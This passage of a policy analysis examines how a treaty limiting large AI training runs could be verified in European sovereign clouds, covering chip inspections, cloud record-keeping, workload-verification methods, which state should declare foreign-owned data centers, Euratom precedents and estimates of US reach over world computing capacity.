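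Scher and Thiergart would point cameras at the chips so that nobody could add, remove or alter them unnoticed between visits, and would monitor what passes through the data center's entrances. They estimate that states could start checking chip counts in less than a year and monitoring entrances in less than two. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in use at nuclear sites, according to the draft agreement's commentary. In a sovereign cloud, a camera might also film an administrator's screen, so the operator would want a say in where it points and who receives the footage.

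*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding kind of audit is not yet feasible. Such an audit would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of hardware samples and constant checks for deception.

The draft agreement would give the host state 24 hours to open a site for a challenge inspection. Officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the visit would have to accept the inspectors, and each state would face at most 20 such visits a year. Short-notice visits are much better at finding hidden hardware than at finding forbidden work. Within a day, an operator could hide customers' names and a customer could stop a forbidden program and delete it,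 but thousands of chips could not be removed unnoticed.

### Cloud companies as record-keepers

The idea that cloud companies could keep records for AI regulators owes much to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes four roles for these companies: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Record-keeping is the easiest because the companies already do it. They have billing and rental records, and usually figures for how much power the machines use and how much data passes between them. Customers can hardly falsify the number of hours they rented, though they can lie about their identity.

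These records are enough to estimate the most computing a customer could have done. A customer who rents 50 H100s for one day could not perform 10^22 operations even with the chips at top speed, and so could not have reached the draft agreement's lower threshold. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a month could perform about 10^24 operations at 40% of the chips' normal top speed, enough to reach the level of a banned run. An operator could clear most customers this way without looking at their work. But a customer could split a large run among several clouds, so someone would have to combine the clouds' records.

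Heim and colleagues were writing about US regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in early 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later. The November 2026 export-control rule on remote access revived part of the idea by requiring operators to investigate their large customers.

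*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that auditors of the largest data centers receive regular anonymized reports of use, which later inspections would check for accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to their customers, a method they rate as new and moderately effective. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include reports on the use of computing power, but only two would require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

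Heim and colleagues warned that this kind of oversight could make it harder for American companies to sell cloud services to foreign governments. A separated cloud reduces the problem, because a European operator keeps the records and could report to its own government instead of to the US government.

### What the operator cannot show

A cloud operator can show inspectors its chips, its electricity use and its customers' accounts, but usually not what a customer computed. Cloud companies do not normally read customers' code or data, and sovereign clouds add technical barriers such as AWS's Nitro design and encryption keys that only the customer holds. A hospital training a permitted model on patient records would get a similar bill to a customer training a banned model on the same number of chips for the same time.

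The operator could look for clues in how the chips behave. Large training runs tend to keep chips steadily busy and make them exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside world. Heim and colleagues cite software that used such data to distinguish ten kinds of AI work with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the test programs themselves, in more controlled conditions than a commercial cloud. Even a 5% error rate could produce many false accusations. Scher and Thiergart point out that a determined state could also disguise its work, for example by accepting 20% slower training to make it look like ordinary use of a finished model.

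Most proposals for checking chip use assume that the chips' owner can explain what the chips are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes these methods as depending on a known, legitimate chip owner who cooperates with the inspectors. In a sovereign cloud, the owner could cooperate fully and still not know what the chips are doing, because only the customer has the code.

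### Checking the work without exposing it

The simplest solution is to ask the customer for access. Under the draft agreement, inspectors could read code and data at the data center, under supervision and with a log of what they opened, but could not take any away. A host state could require operators to get the customer's consent to this before renting out a large cluster. That would take a new law and new contracts, but no new technology. But a customer could show inspectors harmless code and run something else.

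Inspectors could catch this by repeating some of the work. The customer would keep a record of what it ran, and a separate data center that both sides trusted would rerun parts of it and report only whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call such trusted computing facilities "a tall order", since they would handle some of the most valuable secrets a state or company has. European ministries would also object if the facility was outside the EU, because they would have to export data that their sovereign cloud was supposed to keep in Europe.

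Measuring devices could help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the time and a hash of all traffic entering and leaving a data center. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and nobody can practically recover the data from it. If inspectors later had doubts, the data center's operator would have to show that the declared work matched the recorded traffic. In a sovereign cloud, the operator would need the customer's help to do so.

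*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to check declared work from the electric current a chip draws. Its measurements come from an Nvidia H200 fitted with special sensors, a setup far from a working cloud with thousands of chips. An operator would also need to be sure that a foreign device did not copy data or give hackers a way in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that both sides vet the devices, but concludes that states could probably evade these methods until research has advanced substantially.

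Another approach, confidential computing, uses security features in the chips to seal off a program so that even the cloud operator cannot see inside. The hardware also signs a statement identifying the program. A customer might use this to prove one fact about its work, such as whether it used a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. The technology is useful to sovereign clouds apart from inspections, since it also protects customers from the operator.

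Confidential computing is already on sale, but not in a form adequate for a treaty. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that most current work concerns running finished models, not training new ones. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google rents out confidential machines but does not offer this protection through its service for running Gemini models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents such a feature. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that designers have sacrificed resistance to physical attack to keep the chips fast. That weakness is serious for an agreement between rival states, because the state under suspicion could have the chip in its own laboratory.

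Inspectors would need to see the least if they only had to verify limits on the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The chips could still answer users' written questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment and leave cameras behind, but they would not read any code.

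This would need only minor changes to existing technology, but it might rule out services that handle images or video. New training methods could also make the slow links less of an obstacle to training. The approach would suit a cloud like Bleu, whose customers mainly want office software, better than one that rents clusters to AI developers.

Inspectors could also use interviews and whistleblower protections, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers among the most readily available methods. In a sovereign cloud, inspectors would need to interview the customer's engineers, because the operator's staff may not know what the customer ran.

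### Why the supplier might still have to help

Inspectors can count racks and read an electricity meter without the American supplier's help. The supplier's software produces the usage records, so checking them may require its designers to explain how the metering could go wrong, or to provide a hash of the genuine software to compare with the installed version.

With confidential computing, inspectors would also have to rely on the chip maker. Intel runs a service that checks the security features of Intel and Nvidia hardware, including in sovereign clouds, according to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026). The service is independent of the cloud operator, but if a French operator used it, inspectors would have to trust Intel and Nvidia, both American companies.

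Chinese inspectors might well refuse to rely on Nvidia's certificate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with security features inside chips, and describes scanning a chip to confirm that it matches its published design as an open research problem. External devices partly avoid this problem because both sides can examine them before installation. A Chinese inspector might trust a jointly built power sensor more than the certificate, and a French operator could probably install one without Google's help.

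An unwilling supplier could claim that the information is a trade secret. EU trade secrets law allows disclosures that EU or national law requires, so a French or German statute could overcome this objection for documents in Europe. Such a statute would be harder to enforce for design files in the United States. The operator's license may also forbid showing the supplier's code to outsiders, which could matter at S3NS because it has access to Google's code.

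The US export rules on briefing foreign nationals could be a bigger obstacle, since the draft agreement relies on Chinese inspectors and China is the main target of American chip controls. If the United States joined such an agreement, it could license briefings in advance and limit them to what inspectors needed to know. If it stayed out, a supplier could truthfully tell a European government that US law prevented it from answering the inspectors' questions.

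## Comparing the cases: which state could declare and open each facility

A state needs more help from the American supplier to declare some clouds than others. The table applies the four tests to the host state and the United States for each arrangement. Its entries are inferred from the law and from what the companies have published, and they assume that the host state has passed a law requiring operators to cooperate with inspectors.

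| Cloud and state | Knows what is there? | Can compel the operator? | Can admit inspectors? | Would others believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Boundary: Ireland | Irish sites only; some logs may be in the US | Yes, through Microsoft's local business | Yes | On chip numbers, after a visit; less on use |
| EU Data Boundary: United States | Probably all sites, through headquarters | Yes, through the parent | No | Not without Irish help |
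| AWS European Sovereign Cloud: Germany | Yes, from local inventory and billing | Yes, through the German companies | Yes | Mostly, though Amazon wrote the software |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud: United States | Rough chip numbers, few customer details | Only by pressing Amazon | No | Not without German help |
| S3NS: France | Yes, including inventories that ANSSI requires | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though the state is an interested party |
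| S3NS: United States | Little beyond Google's view of the accounts | No; it can press Google or Thales | No | Hardly |
| Bleu: France | Yes, from the operator's records | Yes | Yes | As for S3NS, but without a confirmed qualification |
| Bleu: United States | Perhaps some license figures | No; it can press Microsoft, Orange or Capgemini | No | Hardly |

For every cloud, the state where a facility is located can let inspectors in, because that power comes from its territory. Ownership affects what a state can find out about the facility and what it can compel.

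From Microsoft to AWS to the two French companies, the host state's position improves and the American one weakens, though not by the same amount at each step. The host state gains the most between Microsoft and AWS, because Germany can get most of the AWS records from companies on its own soil. The United States loses the most between AWS and the two French companies, which no American company controls.

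### One building, two possible declarations

The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, does not settle which state should declare a cloud like the one in Brandenburg. It requires each party to ensure that all large chip clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities, and to submit a register of "their" clusters. Since jurisdiction can rest on territory or nationality, Germany could list a cluster in Brandenburg because it is in Germany, and the United States could list it because Amazon is American. If both did and nobody matched the serial numbers, the same chips would be counted twice.

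Each government could also leave it to the other to declare the chips. Germany might argue that "their" clusters are those owned by a country's own companies, and the United States might reply that the cluster is Germany's because the building is there. Both readings are defensible, and the cluster would then appear in neither country's register.

The draft is clearer about entry. In a challenge inspection, access "must be granted by the nation in which the site is present". A state could therefore have to declare a site that it has no power to open. The draft's rules on research do address divided responsibility. The commentary gives the example of a company in one country hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and the ban on assisting prohibited research holds every state involved responsible. The draft has no equivalent rule for the register.

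The draft contains the phrase "jurisdiction or control" only where its commentary quotes the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft's challenge inspections. The convention allows such inspections in a party's territory "or in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that party. That wording suits a military base abroad, but in a sovereign cloud, "control" could refer to Amazon's ownership of the German companies, Google's authorship of the software or the US government's power to license chips. If export licensing counted as control, the United States would have to declare most of the world's AI chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project outside the United States for which they had chip information.

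The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has rules for one state's facility on another state's soil. If both states are parties, the state whose facility it is carries out the treaty's duties, and the host must help inspectors reach the site and do their work. Both states get notice at the same time, and either can reject a proposed inspector in advance. But the convention defines a "host state" as one that has facilities "of another State" on its territory, and the US government does not own the cloud facilities in Brandenburg.

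Ordinary chemical plants are a closer precedent. The US *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explain that the convention's requirements apply to commercial companies and individuals. In practice, states declare the plants on their own soil, whoever owns them. If an AI agreement followed that practice, Germany would declare the Brandenburg cloud even though Amazon is a US company.

### A cluster of 10,000 chips

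Suppose a European data center has a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The chips would cost a little over $300 million at the 2025 price used in the draft agreement, and the servers would draw about 12.5 megawatts. The cluster would be 625 times the size at which the draft requires a declaration. Under the draft's efficiency assumptions, a training run on the cluster could reach the level that requires approval in about 17 minutes and the banned level in about 28 hours.

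The drafters think intelligence services could probably find data centers down to about this size. China might therefore know about the building before anyone declared it, without knowing who was using the chips.

The cluster could be at a Microsoft site in Ireland, in the AWS cloud in Brandenburg, or at S3NS or Bleu in France. The table sets out three situations, and China has joined the agreement in all of them.

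| | US and host state are parties | Only the US is a party | Only the host state is a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The host state, if the treaty follows territory | The US for Microsoft and perhaps AWS; nobody for S3NS or Bleu | The host state |
| Who can compel | The host state; the US too for Microsoft, and indirectly for AWS | The US for Microsoft, and indirectly for AWS; the host state under its own law, if it chooses | The host state |
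| Who can admit | The host state, which has agreed to | The host state, which has no duty to | The host state, which has agreed to |
| What China would doubt | Whether two friendly governments are telling the truth about the chips' use | Whether forbidden work has moved to Europe | Whether the host state can see past American software |

If both governments have joined the treaty, Irish officials could count the chips at the Microsoft site, and Microsoft could supply the logs it keeps in the United States. In Brandenburg, the treaty could satisfy the Data Act's exception for international agreements, so the German directors would have less reason to withhold records from the United States. S3NS and Bleu could give their records to France, and Google and Microsoft could explain how the metering works.

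China would have several things to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking that declared work is what the operator claims from checking that known data centers have no unexplained use and that nobody has hidden others. China could send inspectors to count the chips in a known building. It would be harder for China to rule out that the United States and Germany had agreed to describe a banned training run as something harmless. An American check on a German declaration would therefore reassure Japan more than it would reassure China.

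#### When only the United States has joined

This situation could well arise, because the draft agreement starts with the United States and China and adds other countries over time. If each state declared only the facilities on its own territory, the European cluster would not appear in any register. The United States could fill the gap for Microsoft and partly for AWS, but not for S3NS or Bleu.

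Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party with a facility in a country that has not joined must take "all necessary measures" to get the host to accept inspectors. If it fails, it must demonstrate that it took them. Under a similar rule for AI, a well-documented refusal from the German government might clear the United States of blame, but China would learn little from it about what the 10,000 chips were doing.

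A European government could agree to visits without joining the treaty, but the draft would give it strong reasons to join. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. They could also impose sanctions on a country if they had credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence, and take cyber or military action as a last resort.

China would worry that Europe had become a loophole. The draft requires each party to stop any "entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the training limits. That probably covers an American AI company that rents the Brandenburg cluster, because the company is American wherever its chips are. It would not cover a French company that rented the same number of chips from S3NS, so China would have more reason to worry about the cloud furthest from US control.

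#### When only the host state has joined

The draft agreement could not start without the United States, which is one of its two founding members. The United States could be outside an agreement only later, if it withdrew with 12 months' notice, or if other countries made a different one. A withdrawing state would have to remove large chip clusters from its own territory or disable them. That duty would not cover American-owned clusters in Europe, which Ireland or Germany would still have to declare.

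For all four clouds, the host state could compel the operator and admit inspectors, but it might lose American help with logs, sales records and technical briefings. Ireland would lose most because it depends on Microsoft's headquarters for records. France would lose least, although it would still want explanations of the American software.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers places on a party's territory that are under the "jurisdiction or control" of a non-party. The territorial state must then do everything required of both a host state and an inspected state, or demonstrate that it tried. Germany could hardly use this clause to excuse itself from opening the Brandenburg cloud, since German law applies there in full. An American military base in Germany would be a much better example of the problem the clause addresses.

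American ownership could also be a problem. The draft allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence. It does not specify whether a German company with an American parent would count as German once the United States was no longer a party. On a strict reading, Germany might have to make Amazon sell the cluster. S3NS and Bleu would be safer, because Google has only a minority stake in S3NS and Bleu has no American shareholder.

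### Three rules for assigning declarations

An agreement could avoid these disputes by stating which state declares a data center with foreign owners or suppliers. It could choose the state where the data center is located, the parent company's state, or both, with a system for comparing their figures.

A major advantage of declaration by territory is that the state that declares a site can also open it. The rule would also still work if a site changed owners. If Amazon sold the Brandenburg cloud to a French company, Germany would still declare it and inspectors would still go to the same place.

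Its weakness is that cloud companies' networks cross borders. Once AWS opens its planned site in Portugal, for example, a customer could split a large training job between that site and the one in Brandenburg, and each government would see only the part run in its own country.

If the parent company's home state declared each facility, the United States would list Microsoft's whole network, including its sites in Norway and Switzerland. France would declare S3NS, because Thales controls it, and Bleu, because both of its parents are French. A venture owned equally by a French company and a German one would need a tie-breaker. If a company changed owners, its chips could move from one state's register to another's while staying in the same place.

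The larger objection is that the parent company's home state cannot open a foreign site to inspectors. It might not even get accurate records, as the AWS case shows. European governments would dislike a rule requiring the US government to report on clouds they chose partly to keep American officials away from their data. China would have to rely on its main rival's inventory of much of the world's chips.

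A joint rule could make the host state responsible for the declaration and require the home state to report separately what its companies own, operate or have sold there. The treaty body would match the two lists by serial number so that each chip counted once. Suppose Germany declared 10,000 chips in Brandenburg, but American sales records showed 11,200 shipped to Amazon's German companies. Germany would have to account for the other 1,200. Some might be in a warehouse or in another country, such as Portugal. Germany could not explain the gap by saying the chips were broken, because the draft agreement counts broken chips too. If Germany had no good explanation, other parties would have grounds to request a challenge inspection.

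The comparison is useful only if the lists come from different records. If Germany used the local inventory and the United States used Amazon's copy of it, a perfect match would prove very little. Sales records would be a better check. For S3NS and Bleu, the United States has no American operator to ask, so its list would come almost entirely from sales records. That list might be less complete than the one for Brandenburg, but more independent.

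There is a precedent for sharing the work between an American party and European hosts. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and some of the American missile sites were in Europe. Three days after signing that treaty, the United States signed the *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain. In it, the five European countries agreed to let Soviet inspectors in.

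A host country had to approve the inspectors' flight plan within 90 minutes of hearing of it. It had to help them reach the site within nine hours of the Soviet Union naming it, though the host might learn which site it was only an hour before the team left the airport. The host could examine the inspectors' equipment with the Americans, and could object to individual inspectors only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal record or an earlier expulsion.

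The United States remained "fully responsible" to the Soviet Union for the American sites, while the host countries took on only the duties in their own agreement. That division made sense for missiles that belonged to the US government. The reverse would be better for a commercial cloud, with Germany answering for the Brandenburg declaration and the United States promising to supply sales records and license the suppliers' briefings. The treaty would need to state this, or each government could blame the other for a false figure.

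### Could the EU declare for its members?

Nuclear operators in the European Union already report directly to the European Commission rather than through their own governments. This system is based on the 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which is legally separate from the Union but uses the same institutions. The European Commission (2023) describes the supervision of nuclear material as an exclusive Euratom competence, which the Commission exercises for all the member states.

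Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, explains how Euratom safeguards work in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). The operator of a nuclear installation must declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission and keep records of the nuclear material there. The Commission's inspectors may enter "at all times" and have access to the places, data and people they need. The Commission must consult a member state before sending a particular inspector there for the first time, but not before each visit. If someone refuses an inspection, the president of the EU's Court of Justice must decide within three days whether to order it.

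The Commission can also punish operators directly, and its most severe sanction is to take away their nuclear material. It has imposed sanctions in eight cases. Most were warnings, but in 1990 it placed a German nuclear fuel company under administration. An AI version of this system could let the Commission collect chip inventories from S3NS, Bleu, AWS and Microsoft under one set of rules and send, for example, a Spanish inspector to count chips in Germany.

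Euratom has also worked with inspectors from outside Europe. Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons are parties to an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Commission passes reports to the agency. The European Commission (2025) explains that the Euratom treaty requires it to ensure compliance with the safeguards commitments Euratom makes in international agreements. The EU and its members could similarly sign an AI agreement together, under which the Commission would file the declarations and each host state would admit the inspectors.

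In the 1950s the United States was the world's largest supplier of nuclear material, and it insisted that its exports be traceable and be used only for civilian purposes. According to Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, Euratom's founders included safeguards mainly so that Europe could import that material, though some also saw them as a way to stop Germany from developing nuclear weapons. If the United States required similar guarantees for AI chip sales to Europe, European governments might again prefer inspectors from their own institutions to American ones.

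Copying Euratom for AI would require the member states to give up more power than they have so far agreed to. They transferred their powers over nuclear safeguards by treaty, and every member would have to ratify a comparable change to the EU treaties. Ordinary EU legislation might be enough for commercial data centers, but the treaties leave national security to the member states.

Military use would be especially hard to handle. Euratom's safeguards do not cover nuclear material that is being specially processed for defense, or that is in a military establishment after such processing. France, the EU's only nuclear-armed member, therefore keeps its weapons material outside the system while the Commission supervises its civilian material. AI chips need no such processing before a defense ministry can use them. A company could rent the 10,000-chip cluster to a hospital group in the morning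 and a weapons program in the afternoon, so an EU register would need to keep counting the chips even when inspectors could not ask what they were being used for.

Euratom's inspectors also focus on whether declared material has gone missing, and do not routinely use methods such as environmental sampling to search for undeclared activities. China would want an AI agreement to cover hidden data centers too, and the Commission would need intelligence from member states to look for them.

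A single European declaration could reduce the number of inspections. The draft agreement limits challenge inspections to 20 a year for each party. That would total 540 if the EU's 27 members joined separately, but might be only 20 if the Union counted as one party. Other countries would probably demand a higher limit before accepting the EU in place of its members. In return, they would get a declaration from an institution that depends less on S3NS and Bleu than the French government does, and one list for companies with sites in several member states.

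### How much of the world's computing is at stake

Richardson and colleagues estimated how much foreign computing the United States might reach through American operators. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 other countries, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of the value was 56%.

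The researchers then added the computing inside the United States, which they put at 54% of the world's capacity using an estimate from the Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. The remaining 46% is abroad. If American companies operate 48% of that, the total within possible US reach is:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The result is about 76% of the world's computing capacity, or about 80% if the AI share of 56% takes the place of 48%.

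Sovereign clouds could lower the figure if they replaced American operators. Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that operators beyond US reach took over half of the foreign capacity that American companies run. The American share abroad would fall from 48% to 24%, and the total would be:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.24) ≈ 0.65

Even a change on that scale would leave about 65% of the world's capacity within possible US reach. If American companies lost all their foreign capacity, the figure would still be 54%, because so much computing is in the United States. A move to AWS's German companies would not lower the figure, since Amazon owns them. A move to Bleu probably would, although a US court might still have some power over Orange or Capgemini.

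These numbers are rough. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction of AI data centers. They used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, but a dollar may buy less capacity in one country than in another, and part of the investment goes to land and buildings. Synergy's 54% also comes from a count of "hyperscale" data centers, the very large sites that a few companies run, so that figure may not hold for all computing.

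The largest gap is that 36% of the investment value had no identified operator. The 48% figure includes none of this value. Among projects with a known operator, American companies had about 75% of the value, and if the same were true of the rest, the worldwide figure would be about 89% instead of 76%. But the researchers found little public information on Chinese data centers, so the American share is probably overstated.

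"Reach" also covers very different relationships. Once the researchers had checked that a company such as Equinix, which rents out data center space, had an operating role in the project, they counted it as an operator by default. A landlord may know how much electricity a tenant uses without knowing which chips the tenant has. None of these relationships gives the United States a right to inspect a site abroad.

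The sovereign clouds are probably too small to change the overall pattern at present, though nobody outside the companies can be sure without published chip counts. AWS's planned €7.8 billion investment in Germany is between 2% and 3% of the investment in the dataset at recent exchange rates, and Amazon will own what it buys.

By a rough calculation, operators beyond US reach would have to take over about 2.2% of the capacity outside the United States to lower the 76% figure by one percentage point. In this dataset, that corresponds to nearly $8 billion of investment, enough to buy the chips for about 25 clusters of 10,000 H100s. Neither S3NS nor Bleu has announced anything that suggests AI capacity on that scale.
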